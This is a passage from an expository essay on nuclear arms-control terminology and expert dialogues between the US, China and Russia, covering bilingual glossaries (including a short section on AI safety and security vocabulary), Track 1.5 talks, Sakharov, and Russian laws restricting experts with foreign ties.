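Ming-Shih Lu, retired from Brookhaven National Laboratory, chaired the five American members. They included Richard Garwin and Alastair Iain Johnston, the political scientist who had asked whether China was learning or merely adapting. Tian Dongfeng led ten Chinese members, eight of them from the weapons academy CAEP or its institute IAPCM, including Hu Side and Sun Xiangli. The US Energy Department paid for the study. General Qian Shaojun, who had insisted on a letter from the department before its laboratories could work with CAEP again, supervised the Chinese review.

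The Chinese side drew up the first list of terms. The two teams worked mostly by email, met twice to go over the text, and settled the final list in November 2007. They gave most terms only a translation. If a term had several counterparts in the other language, they wrote a common definition and printed it in both languages. If a term had several uses within one language, they gave several definitions. "Nuclear weapon" has four, including one from NATO and one from Russia.

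In the preface, the teams allowed for cases where they could not agree. They named none, but some entries hint at them. According to the entry for "limited deterrence" (有限威慑), scholars have no agreed definition. "Strategic defense" (战略防御) can mean either fighting defensively until one is strong enough to attack, a sense familiar from Mao's writings on war, or defeating an enemy's long-range nuclear weapons. An American who read a Chinese officer's call for better 战略防御 might report that China was planning a missile shield.

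The teams also included an entry on "assassin's mace" (杀手锏), which some American analysts had taken for the name of a class of secret Chinese weapons. Johnston had argued in 2002 that it was an everyday idiom. The teams traced the term to classical novels, in which a fighter suddenly throws a metal mace at his opponent, and defined it as a special skill saved for a critical moment.

### Deterrence and compellence

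Deterrence means using a threat to stop an opponent from doing something, while compellence means using one to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw its troops. The usual Chinese word for deterrence is 威慑 (*weishe*), from characters for power and for frightening someone. The word doesn't indicate whether the frightened side should refrain from acting or give way. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science that appeared in English in 2005, describes deterrence as serving both purposes.

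The glossary uses separate Chinese terms for deterrence and compellence. It defines deterrence, 威慑 (*weishe*), in the US Defense Department's words as "the prevention from action by fear of the consequences," and translates compellence as 威逼 (*weibi*), whose second character means to force. Scientists who had the book could be precise with each other, but Chinese officers could go on using 威慑 for both concepts.

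Suppose a Chinese officer writes that China must strengthen 威慑 against supporters of Taiwanese independence. An American who reads "deterrence" will probably take this as a warning against a formal declaration of independence, and may conclude that there is little danger unless Taiwan makes one. But the officer may also want to force Taiwan to undo something it has already done, and Washington could then face a crisis it thought it had avoided. Conversely, if an American official promises to strengthen deterrence in Asia, a Chinese reader may expect new American demands and recommend building more missiles to resist them.

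Li Bin has argued that Chinese leaders long avoided calling their own policy nuclear deterrence because they associated the term with coercion. The glossary's entry on China's "self-defensive nuclear strategy" still has a trace of this avoidance. The English text gives the goal as "deterring other countries" from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. The Chinese text uses the verb 遏制, to check or contain, which the glossary also uses for America's containment of the Soviet Union.

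The word 威慑 (deterrence) appears only at the end of the entry, where the English has "a credible nuclear deterrent force." The Chinese text does not include a word for "credible" and refers only to the deterrent role of the weapons China has. To an American strategist, a deterrent is credible if the enemy believes it would survive an attack and be used, so the English sounds like a commitment to build whatever that takes. The mismatch comes from the Chinese government's own translation of its 2006 defense white paper, which the English closely follows, and neither team of experts removed it.

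### Strategic stability

American arms control specialists usually call a nuclear relationship stable if neither side would gain by striking first or by building more weapons. The glossary translates "strategic stability" as 战略稳定性 but does not define it. Most terms in the glossary are undefined, so this does not prove a disagreement, but the American and Chinese governments have used the term differently. In a joint statement in June 2016, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin criticized the purely military meaning as too narrow. They wanted strategic stability to include political conditions too, such as respect for other states' interests and no interference in their affairs.

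That year, China objected that an American missile defense radar planned for South Korea would damage strategic stability. In the narrow sense of the term, the objection concerned what the radar could detect, and American officials offered China a technical briefing. In the broad sense, China was also objecting to an American alliance growing stronger near its border, which radar data could not address. An American official who knew only the narrow sense might think the briefing had dealt with the complaint.

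But Li Bin objected to the same radar on narrow technical grounds. He wrote in 2016 that from South Korea it could see the backs of Chinese warheads early in flight, which might help American defenses tell them from decoys and so weaken China's deterrent. Agreeing on every definition would not necessarily have settled the two governments' dispute about the radar.

The vagueness has also suited Washington. In 2010 the Obama administration adopted strategic stability with China as a goal without saying whether the United States accepted that China could always retaliate against it. Chinese experts have often pressed for a clear answer, and an agreed definition would have made it harder for Washington to avoid one.

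### Safety and security

Chinese uses 安全 (*anquan*) for both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from people who mean harm). To distinguish the two, nuclear specialists used 安保 or 保安 for security. The glossary defined 核武器安全性, nuclear weapon safety, as the ability to avoid accidents, and 核武器保安性, nuclear weapon security, as the ability to prevent unauthorized use.

The book does not follow this consistently. In the entry on China's nuclear strategy, the English text refers to the "security and reliability" of Chinese weapons, while the Chinese has 安全性, which the book defines as safety. The entry on the convention for protecting nuclear material has the opposite mistake, using "safety" in a sentence about preventing terrorism. The Chinese title uses 核安全 for "nuclear security," but inside the book the same term means "nuclear safety" in 核安全公约, the Nuclear Safety Convention.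 The Chinese library record files the book under nuclear engineering and safety technology, though much of it is about warheads and deterrence.

A mistake of this kind could matter for the electronic locks that Harold Agnew's Chinese hosts had asked for, which are a security measure. If an American official later reconsidered the request and read in English that China ensured the security of its weapons, he might conclude that China no longer needed the locks. But by the authors' definition, the Chinese text promised only that the weapons would not go off by accident.

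### The five powers' glossary

In 2011 the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, known as the P5, set up a working group to write a glossary. China coordinated the work and submitted the first edition to the treaty's review conference in 2015. The National Academies credit the 2008 glossary with leading to this one, which is plausible because China already had specialists who had done such a project. But the 2010 review conference had also asked the nuclear powers to be more open, and the five presented their glossary as a response. China, which does not publish the size of its arsenal, could easily offer definitions. The P5 probably modeled their glossary on the scientists' work and wrote it in large part because of the conference's request.

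The second edition, P5 (2022), has definitions in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The working group had to reach consensus on every entry. The section on strategic policy takes up less than three pages, compared with about fourteen for international safeguards. It has three terms: "de-target" (not aiming missiles at any country in peacetime), "nuclear declaratory policy," and "positive security assurances" (promises to help a non-nuclear state that suffers or is threatened with nuclear attack). Deterrence and strategic stability are both missing.

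The five may have avoided the hardest terms, or they may have left out terms that the 2015 edition already covered. The foreword does not settle this. The English version has "60 new terms," while the Chinese version has 60 entries in all. Both can be right only if every entry is new.

The five did separate safety (核安全) from security (核安保). They also agreed that the definitions had no legal status and committed nobody to a position in negotiations. This probably made consensus easier, but it also let a government accept a definition without changing its policy.

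### How much is about words

If a disagreement is only about words, explaining them should end it. This works for "assassin's mace" and, with some care, for 安全. But a better translation would not settle the disagreement over "no first use" (不首先使用核武器), which the 2008 glossary translates without a definition. Both governments know what the term means, but China promises it, the United States does not, and many Americans doubt that China would keep the promise in a war it was losing.

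Sun Xiangli's writing supports the same conclusion. She has described China's strategy as nuclear deterrence based on retaliation, in terms an American can easily follow. She could adopt the American vocabulary without accepting American ideas about how many weapons deterrence requires.

Li Bin offers a third explanation in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, which he edited with Tong Zhao for the Carnegie Endowment in 2016. He argues that American experts look for threats from particular rivals, while Chinese experts worry more about broad weaknesses, especially falling behind in technology. Americans might therefore see a new Chinese research program as preparation to fight them when China mainly wants to keep up. If he is right, some disagreements come from habits of thought that a glossary cannot easily correct. But a government that wants a new weapon can also claim that it is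 only keeping up, so it is hard to distinguish his explanation from one based on ordinary interests.

### AI terms

The same word causes trouble in AI, where 人工智能安全 can mean either AI safety or AI security. AI safety is mostly about preventing harm from systems that malfunction or pursue the wrong goals, while AI security is mostly about stopping attackers from stealing, sabotaging or misusing them. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, a translator using the ordinary Chinese term would have had to translate both names the same way.

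Suppose a Chinese official offers to cooperate on 人工智能安全, which can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security." If the interpreter says "AI security," American officials may refuse because they suspect a request for help with cyber defense, even if the Chinese official wanted to discuss accidents. If the interpreter says "AI safety," the Americans may send experts on testing models to meet regulators who want to discuss data leaks.

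The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have been working on AI vocabulary as part of their unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. They formed a working group in 2023. The nuclear scientists wrote common definitions, but Brookings and CISS chose to publish their own separately. This makes it easier to see where they differ, and neither team has to accept wording that its government might reject.

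The American half is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The Chinese half began with Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). These two documents mostly cover weapons, command and the technology itself. In February 2025 the two sides exchanged 20 terms about AI risk, and each side defined nine. The two sides added "loss of control" in January 2026. The Brookings glossary has no entry for AI safety or AI security.

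| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated | Unacceptable if it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human prediction |
| Meaningful human control | Informed decisions, enough information to judge legality, and proper testing and training | Not an official military term; understood as human confirmation at critical points, such as before a strike |
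| Decision point | The time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision | Closest concept is the commander's decision after receiving orders and judging the situation |
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system | A thing fails to work by set rules or as people want, or humans lose the ability to manage it |

The first row matters most for an agreement. If the two governments agreed to ban "autonomous weapons," an American might think the ban covered any weapon that picks its own targets. Under the Chinese definition, a weapon with a working off switch could still be acceptable. That wording comes from a position paper that China submitted to United Nations talks in 2022, so it reflects China's policy preference for prohibiting a narrow class of weapons and regulating the rest.

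"Loss of control" looks more like a real language problem. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing and started from the everyday word 失控, which people also use for a skidding car. A drone that leaves its course because of a software fault is 失控 even if its operator can still shut it down. If a Chinese report of such an accident reached Washington as a "loss of control" incident, officials might think an AI system had escaped human oversight.

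English speakers can misread the American half too. Many AI researchers use "existential risk" for threats that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. Brookings defines it much more broadly, to include any event that would permanently harm a fifth of the world's population.

Some Chinese analysts think the choice of AI terms is political. A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS argues that American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" makes American companies look like both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it. It notes that Europe prefers "ethics," which suits its experience as a regulator, and that China calls AI safety a global public good. The argument also applies to Beijing, since treating safety as a public good supports China's claim to a say in how everyone governs AI.

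There is little evidence that anyone outside the dialogue uses the AI definitions. Brookings describes its own definitions as unofficial and expects government policy to supersede them. The teams kept adding terms after the first release, so they evidently found the work useful. In May 2026 the Chinese and American presidents agreed to start official talks on AI. Officials could use the two glossaries to prepare, but they would still have to work out which kind of 安全 (safety or security) each side wanted to discuss.

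## Whether dialogue partners speak for themselves or for the state

Two experts who agree on what their words mean must still judge whether the other is giving a personal opinion or a government's. An expert with official approval can carry messages in both directions, as Zhu Guangya's colleagues did when they reported to him every night in October 1988, but may only repeat a position foreigners could have read in a white paper. An independent expert can say something new but may have no way to reach the government, which may also punish the attempt.

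### Sakharov and the official scientists

Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later campaigned for human rights, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. On January 22, 1980, after he denounced the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet government sent him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. That spring, visitors from six countries still heard one of his papers at an unofficial seminar in a Moscow scientist's home, according to The Press' *Scientists defy Kremlin* (1980). But he could not speak publicly about nuclear arms control again until 1987.

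American scientists had to decide whether to keep meeting the Soviet scientists who still had their posts. The U.S. Congress' *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980) records a January 31 hearing at which Representative George Brown proposed a one-year halt to most official scientific travel between the two countries, though he wanted Americans to follow their own consciences. The Federation of American Scientists was asking scientists to pledge not to join official exchanges until Sakharov returned. According to *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*, the US academy initially halted its joint meetings for six months. The halt lasted until 1985 but never covered the arms control talks.

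As a result, the Americans kept talking to a delegation that the party supervised. On December 16, 1980, when Sakharov was in his eleventh month of exile in Gorky, the party leadership approved preliminary talks with the US academy about arms limitation. The top-secret decree, the CPSU Central Committee's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (1980), ordered the Soviet Academy to submit proposals for the delegation's members and instructions.

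The federation resumed contact in 1983, when it answered the Soviet scientists' letter about missile defense. Von Hippel told Spencer (1995), in the interview *Frank von Hippel (physicist), 1995*, that the federation's leaders had decided Sakharov would want them to put the danger of nuclear war ahead of his situation. Jeremy Stone made sure Sakharov's case was on the agenda when they met Velikhov's committee.

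On December 16, 1986, Gorbachev decided to let Sakharov return to Moscow, as Mervis reported in *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists*. Two months later, Velikhov held an international forum on nuclear disarmament there, and Sakharov planned to speak. On February 11, Stone and von Hippel visited Sakharov's apartment to discuss what he would say.

At Reykjavik the previous October, Gorbachev and Reagan had failed to agree on deep cuts in missiles because Reagan would not limit his missile defense program. Sakharov thought the Soviet Union should accept the cuts anyway. He expected the American program to collapse because it was infeasible and too expensive, whereas the usual argument for tying missile cuts to limits on defenses assumes that interceptors work. He and Stone agreed that if the United States did build the system, the Soviet Union could add enough missiles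 to overwhelm it at much lower cost.

The KGB had bugged the apartment, and its chief sent Gorbachev a transcript. Sakharov's views thus reached Gorbachev after seven years in which Sakharov had almost no way to influence policy. Von Hippel and Kurokawa report that someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined parts of the transcript, mostly facts about the balance of forces.

Sakharov made the same argument publicly at the forum. Andrei Kokoshin, one of Velikhov's deputies, debated him and defended the government's position. Before the end of the year, Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles without limiting missile defense, and in 1991 he signed START, which reduced long-range weapons.

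The Soviet government thus moved to the position of Sakharov, the independent scientist. But Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev and others had been giving him the same advice in private, so Sakharov's speech was probably not decisive. Sakharov may have made the change easier to defend, since nobody could accuse a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb of not understanding the weapons. He could speak only because Gorbachev had let him come home, so an independent expert's influence may depend on the government almost as much as an official expert's does.

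Kokoshin defended the official line on missile defense in his debate with Sakharov, but he may have privately agreed with Sakharov. The debate shows only what Soviet policy was that February. Spencer's interview with von Hippel suggests that official experts can also help change policy, as Kokoshin did on tanks. Kokoshin, whom von Hippel had first taken for a "minder," put ideas on nonoffensive defense into one of Gorbachev's speeches and later showed them to von Hippel.

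### The strategic nuclear dynamics dialogue

From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese experts held 22 meetings on nuclear policy, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Beijing series was called the China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, was the main American organizer for most of this period. Its chief partner was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which has ties to the Chinese army. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent $5 million on the 22 meetings, or roughly $230,000 each.

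The meetings were Track 1.5, so officials could attend. Pacific Forum CSIS (2013) lists 23 senior Chinese participants at the January 2013 meeting in Beijing. Nine were military officers, and others came from the Foreign Ministry and CAEP, China's nuclear weapons academy. At least a dozen of the 28 Americans were serving officials, so the Chinese also had to work out when an American was speaking for the government.

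Santoro and Gromoll, who both regularly took part in the series, review it in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020). Santoro also helped organize the meetings, and the Pentagon agency that had funded them sponsored the review. The two write that the Chinese arrived at the first meetings with "stilted, pre-cooked talking points," and that people took three to five years to speak more freely. Officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away from the early meetings. From about 2009 they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, and later they moved to the table and gave papers.

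The most useful exchange may have been about satellites. Some Chinese participants thought that if China quickly destroyed American satellites in a war, the United States would have to back down, because its forces depend on them. The Americans said this could make the war much worse and might even justify a nuclear response. The Chinese seemed incredulous. This misunderstanding could have started a nuclear war, and neither government could have learned of it from the other's white papers.

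The Americans also wanted the meetings to lead to official talks. In 2008 the two defense ministries held one seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon, but China postponed the next one after an American arms sale to Taiwan. By February 2015 the organizers were calling for official talks in the subtitle of a conference report, "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue" (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro (2015), in *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations*). The Chinese side had begun to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well, and the Americans warned that they might stop funding the unofficial meetings.

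The Chinese hosts postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, writes in a chapter of *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) that they cited new American sanctions on the Chinese army's weapons procurement department and its head. No officers from China's missile force came to the 2019 meeting in Hawaii. According to Yao, Chinese participants were having trouble getting visas, and American border officers had harassed several of them. The Pentagon agency gave the Chinese until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing meeting, then formally ended the series.

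### Roberts's assessment

Brad Roberts, who runs a research center at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, attended most of the meetings and briefly helped organize them. He was the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear policy from 2009 to 2013. He divides the series into three phases, in which the experts first explained their countries' policies, then discussed the debates behind them, and finally lost momentum.

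| Subject | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Chinese experts deny that the two countries deter each other | They argue in front of the Americans about no first use and the size of China's arsenal | They complain about missile defense in terms close to Russia's |
| War over Taiwan | Both sides, especially the Chinese, doubt it would turn nuclear | Each side expects the other to face the decision to escalate | Discussion moves to confrontations short of war |
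| Openness about weapons | The Chinese say that leaders must build trust first | The experts compile a list of possible confidence-building measures | The Chinese repeat arguments from the 1990s |

Roberts thinks the Americans learned why their assurances about missile defense failed. American officials often said that their defenses could not stop the large attack that China was capable of launching. Chinese analysts took this as an assurance about an attack that China did not plan to make, because China promises not to use nuclear weapons first. It would be retaliating with whatever had survived an American strike, and a defense too weak to stop a hundred missiles might stop five.

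The United States did not change its assurances after learning this, and Roberts is quite critical of his own side for it. He also writes that the number of American experts on the subject hardly grew in 15 years, while China trained many young people and brought in new institutions.

Chinese experts had trouble influencing their government too. The Communist Party rejected their apparently unanimous advice to accept the Obama administration's invitation to official talks. Some American warnings may have backfired. The Americans said it was dangerous for China to base nuclear and conventional missiles together, since an attack on one kind might hit the other. Chinese participants told them that this concern made China more confident it had been right to base them together.

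Roberts concludes that the dialogue was a success and exceeded expectations. He credits it with correcting misperceptions, informing policy in both countries, and training younger experts. It failed to produce official talks or a common understanding of what might start a nuclear war. He admits that the organizers had no clearly defined objectives at the start, so expectations were easy to exceed. He gives specific evidence of what the Americans learned, but much less that the meetings informed policy. His complaint that Washington ignored the findings counts against that claim.

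### The buildup nobody mentioned

In June 2021, the *Washington Post* reported that China was building more than 100 missile silos in its western desert. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads and projects 1,000 by 2030. For 15 years, Chinese participants had told the Americans that China would not seek nuclear parity with the United States. In 2008 they said that party leaders wanted to improve the quality of China's weapons first, because a large increase in their number would be inconsistent with the country's "peaceful rise."

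Skeptics can fairly ask what the $5 million bought. In *Trans-Pacific Trust and Arms Control*, Christopher Ford (2013) offers a standard for judging the dialogue, though he doesn't discuss it himself. He told a Chinese military conference in 2012 that arms control is mainly about information, because planners who don't know what a rival is building tend to assume the worst. By that standard, the dialogue failed at what mattered most. Some American experts also think China learned more from the meetings than the United States did, including how to criticize American policy more effectively.

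The Chinese participants may have known about the buildup and concealed it, described the policy accurately before the leadership changed it, or not known about the buildup at all. Some of them probably did not know. Li Bin, who had left the weapons program in 1999, wrote in Roberts's volume in December 2020 that China had no plan for parity, and he probably believed it. Serving missile force officers were more likely to know, but they had stopped attending by 2019.

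The participants had also given some warning. Santoro and Gromoll record Chinese statements that American missile defenses might force China to build up its own forces, and that China, unlike the Soviet Union, could afford an arms race. An analyst who took these warnings as seriously as the reassurances would have been less surprised. But the warnings were conditional and included no dates or numbers, so they would have been of little use to a military planner.

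Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, offers the fullest defense of the dialogues written after the discovery of the silos. He calls whether they had any real impact "most certainly unanswerable," but denies that China gained more. He argues that the Americans mostly explained documents their government had already published, while China publishes so little that even a guarded conversation was worth having. This is a good answer to the charge that the Americans gave too much away, but it does less to show that what they got in return was reliable.

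The lack of official talks is weaker evidence against the dialogue. McKeon and Melamed write in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that successive American administrations also sought nuclear talks with China through official channels, mostly without success, so there is little reason to expect professors to do better. At a workshop in September 2020, Chinese participants said that Washington's unrealistic hope for official talks had hindered unofficial ones that were useful to both sides.

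### Nuclear dialogues in 2026

Most of these meetings are private, so it is hard to know how many were still taking place in 2026. The US academy's committee and the Chinese Scientists' Group were still holding talks in 2020, according to Yao. In December 2019, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and Pugwash brought together five Americans and 20 Chinese in Shanghai (Pugwash's *The Sino-US Nuclear Strategic Relationship and International Security* (2019)). The American Academy still recommended Track 2 talks with China in its winter 2026 bulletin to reduce the risk of an arms race.

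Six months after the Shanghai meeting of March 2024, Liu Chong, an analyst at a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security, published his impressions of the China-US talks in a Chinese magazine. In *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* (Liu 2024), he refers to a 20-year history, so he apparently regards the current talks as a continuation of the meetings that began in 2004.

### Signs that an expert has room to differ

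Americans in these dialogues paid attention when Chinese participants disagreed with each other, which happened regularly from the late 2000s. Such disagreement suggests that participants are speaking for themselves, but it is stronger evidence when an expert disagrees with settled policy. When Chinese experts argued about no first use in 2008, their leaders were reviewing the policy, so either opinion may have been safe to express. In the mid-2010s, however, several Chinese participants said they favored official talks, which their government was still refusing, and one complained that Beijing "was not listening to us." Even these statements may have suited Beijing, since they gave the Americans a reason to keep paying for the meetings.

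American participants also departed from their government's position. Santoro and Gromoll write that some very senior Americans called their country's vulnerability to Chinese retaliation an "objective fact" but explained that no president could say so publicly.

A second check is to compare what experts say abroad with what they publish at home. This is possible for Liu, who writes in Chinese for Chinese readers and has attended these dialogues since at least 2013, when the organizers listed him as a next-generation scholar. If he repeats official policy in both places, the comparison reveals little about his own views. But an expert who criticizes a policy both at a foreign conference and in a domestic magazine is taking a risk, and is probably sincere. Within a few days, Sakharov said the same thing to his American visitors, with the KGB listening, and at a public forum. A mismatch is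 weaker evidence of insincerity, since an expert may be franker in private because an editor would cut the same remark.

Unplanned questions can also help show whether dialogue partners speak for themselves or for the state. In the mid-1980s Anatoly Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister's son, invited von Hippel to say anything he liked on Soviet television. Von Hippel began to explain why West Europeans feared a Soviet invasion. After about 30 seconds, a crew member jumped up and stopped the recording.

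A refusal to answer can be informative if someone explains it later. In one exercise about a North Korean collapse, the Americans asked the people playing China's leaders what they would do, and they replied by asking what the United States would recommend. Afterwards, they told the Americans privately that if North Korea learned China was discussing its collapse with the United States, it would cause problems that Beijing wanted to avoid.

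## How Russia and China restricted experts with foreign ties

The Soviet government exiled Sakharov for what he said. Later governments in Moscow and Beijing also cared about whom experts worked with abroad and who paid for the work. Russia prosecuted researchers, labeled groups that took foreign money "foreign agents", and eventually expelled foreign organizations. China mostly required foreigners to get permission in advance.

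### Igor Sutyagin

Igor Sutyagin studied military policy at the Institute of the USA and Canada and never had a security clearance. He wrote part of *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the reference book that Pavel Podvig edited at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology's arms control center. He also did freelance work for foreign clients to supplement his salary. On October 27, 1999, officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, searched his apartment and took him away for questioning. Nine days later they charged him with treason.

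That afternoon the FSB also searched the Moscow apartment of Joshua Handler, a doctoral student at Princeton. According to a press report kept by FAS (1999), about ten agents spent seven hours there and took his laptop, address book, maps and answering machine tapes. The FSB searched Podvig's apartment around the same time.

Human Rights Watch's *Case Study* reconstructs the charges from a court decision. Prosecutors said an American military intelligence officer recruited Sutyagin at a 1998 conference in Birmingham, England, using a consultancy called Alternative Futures as cover. Sutyagin allegedly gave the firm material on 36 subjects, including submarines and Russia's missile warning system. He replied that he had a legal contract with the firm and had used only published sources, and his lawyers gave the FSB copies of many of those sources.

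In December 2001 a court in Kaluga sent Sutyagin's case back to the FSB. It found the charges too vague for him to defend himself and noted that the investigators had never checked his sources. Military experts had decided what was secret by applying a Defense Ministry decree that was itself secret, so neither Sutyagin nor the judges could read it. But the court left him in jail, and in April 2004 a Moscow court sentenced him to 15 years, as APS News' *APS Members Urged to Help Jailed Russian Researcher* (2004) reports. Russia released him in July 2010 in a prisoner exchange with the United States.

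Outsiders can't check whether Alternative Futures was a front for spies, but even if it was, its payments would not have made summaries of newspaper articles secret. The governor of Kaluga province said in 2001 that analyzing strategic information and selling it abroad was a crime even if the information came from open sources. By that standard, most independent arms control researchers with foreign clients would be criminals.

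Sutyagin had also interviewed Russian defense officials for a study of civil-military relations in 12 countries, which Canada's defense department had commissioned from two universities. Podvig said that FSB agents questioning those officials implied the study was a spying operation. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Heavy Hand of Russia’s Security Services Highlighted* argued in 2000 that the FSB cared less about winning convictions than about frightening specialists away from Western colleagues.

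The center at the Moscow institute stayed open. The American John Merck Fund's *Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies* (2000) records a grant to the center in February 2000, less than four months after the searches, for "research, analysis and advocacy on Russian nuclear policy." MIT Press published the English edition of Podvig's book in 2001 and listed Sutyagin, then in jail, as a contributor. Podvig left his Moscow job four months after Sutyagin was sentenced, but he had spent most of the previous four years at Princeton, so his departure may have had little to do with the sentence.

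### The foreign agent label

The Russian government next began restricting organizations. A 2006 law required foreign nonprofits to re-register, which the MacArthur Foundation did without trouble. In 2010, according to *A farewell to particles* (2023), President Medvedev withdrew Russia without explanation from an international center that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

The "foreign agent" law of 2012 applied to Russian groups that received any money from abroad and engaged in "political activity." They had to register with the Justice Ministry and put the label on everything they published. To most Russians the words mean "spy" or "traitor." Only one group had registered voluntarily by May 2014, when parliament let the ministry add groups without their consent. In 2016 parliament extended "political activity" to any attempt to influence public policy. Such attempts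 are part of an arms control specialist's job, and the John Merck Fund's grant for "advocacy" would have fit the definition.

The ministry had listed 147 groups by October 2016, of which more than 20 closed, according to Human Rights Watch's chronicle *Russia: Government vs. Rights Groups* (2016). The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2014, finding that the label served the public interest and state sovereignty and was "not intended to persecute or discredit" anyone.

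The PIR Center, Russia's best-known nonproliferation group, joined the list on September 3, 2014. Vladimir Orlov, a journalist, had founded it twenty years earlier after a semester at the nonproliferation center in Monterey. It published a journal called *Yaderny Kontrol* (Nuclear Control) and the first Russian textbook on nonproliferation, and from 2001 it ran a yearly school for young diplomats, scientists and officers. The MacArthur and Ford foundations paid for some of its early work, and the Carnegie Corporation started funding it in 2000. OVD-Info's *Scientific Center of International Studies "PIR"* gives foreign funding as the reason for the listing and names defending Russia's national interests as one of the center's aims. *Russia's NGOs Are Under Increasing Pressure* (Ryzhkov, 2014) reports that listed groups faced more inspections and that many of their partners got scared and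 canceled joint work.

In February 2016, the ministry removed the PIR Center and 15 other groups from the list after acknowledging that they no longer took foreign money. That year the center started a joint master's degree with Monterey and MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Russian diplomats. Students spent their second year in California, so the center had kept Monterey, its main American partner, by bringing in MGIMO, which was close to the Foreign Ministry. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Can a New Generation of Experts Restore Nuclear Security?* (2019) praises the center's stability without mentioning that it had been on the list. Orlov says in the article that the times "call for an understanding of realpolitik."

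The Moscow institute's center had not been added to the list by October 2016, probably because it was part of a state institute. The center's own publications page stops in December 2012, though its staff kept writing elsewhere. Eugene Miasnikov left in 2016 and became an independent expert. armscontrol.ru does not give a reason for his departure.

### Undesirable organizations and MacArthur's departure

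The foreign agent law stigmatized Russians who took foreign money, and a law of May 2015 targeted the foreign organizations that gave it. Prosecutors could declare a foreign organization "undesirable" without a trial if they thought it threatened Russia's constitutional order, defense or security. The organization then had to stop working in Russia. Russians who cooperated with it faced a fine the first time and up to six years in prison if they did it again.

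President Putin had explained the government's thinking to the FSB that spring, saying that Western intelligence services were using nongovernmental groups "to discredit the authorities and destabilize the internal situation in Russia" and were already planning for the next elections (The Moscow Times, 2015).

In July 2015 the upper house of Russia's parliament proposed a "patriotic stop-list" of 12 organizations to investigate. JURIST's *Russia to investigate 12 NGOs as possible ‘undesirables’* (2015) names the MacArthur Foundation among them. The foundation announced later that month that it would leave, and it ended its work in Moscow in August, before prosecutors had ruled on its case. A ban would have put its grantees at risk of prosecution.

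The MacArthur Foundation's *Our Work in Russia* counts more than 1,800 grants in Russia since 1991, worth $107 million. (In 2015 the foundation's president put the total at $173 million, perhaps counting grants to organizations elsewhere.) More than 1,000 of the grants went to individual scholars, journalists and practitioners through an open competition, which launched the careers of many analysts. In 2014, the last full year, 41 Russian organizations shared $5 million. The foundation ended up on the list even though it had spent over $30 million on science at state universities in close partnership with the Education Ministry.

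Russian donors could not easily take its place. The Dynasty Foundation, which the Russian businessman Dmitry Zimin set up in 2002, was the country's largest private funder of physics research, according to Physics Today's *Private Russian science foundation to be dissolved* (2015). In May 2015 the ministry named it a foreign agent. The Calvert Journal's *Major Russian scientific foundation to close after being branded foreign agent* reports that Zimin kept the money he gave Dynasty in a foreign bank account, and that Dynasty was the main sponsor of a group that promoted liberal ideas. Dynasty's board closed the foundation in July.

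### The Carnegie center and the designations since

The Carnegie Endowment's Moscow center stayed open for another seven years. It had published books with chapters by Miasnikov and his predecessor, Anatoli Diakov, and Russian specialists could present their work to foreigners there. On April 8, 2022, six weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the Justice Ministry removed it from the register of foreign organizations, along with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The ministry cited unspecified violations of Russian law, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Analysts Join Exodus as Political Think Tanks Shuttered* (2022). The center had been in Moscow for 28 years and had operated under both laws for most of a decade, so the war explains its closure better than its funding does.

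The Russian government then listed the whole Carnegie Endowment as a foreign agent in April 2023, accusing it of spreading false information about state policy. In July 2024 it listed Carnegie as an undesirable organization, which made it risky for any Russian to take part in a Carnegie project, even abroad. Nobody has published a reason for the second listing.

The "foreign agent" and "undesirable" labels now apply much more widely. Russia has barred foreign agents from state support since December 2022. RFE/RL's *Sakharov Center Says It's Being Evicted From Moscow Premises* reports that Moscow's property department cited this rule when it canceled the center's leases, including the one on Sakharov's former apartment. In August 2024, parliament extended the undesirable law to organizations founded by foreign governments. In May 2025, Yuri Pivovarov became the first member of the Russian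 Academy of Sciences on the foreign agent list. The ministry's grounds were mainly his statements about government policy and the war, according to T-invariant's *Yuri Pivovarov* (2025). Russia declared Dynasty's successor undesirable in August 2025 and the human rights group Memorial undesirable in February 2026.

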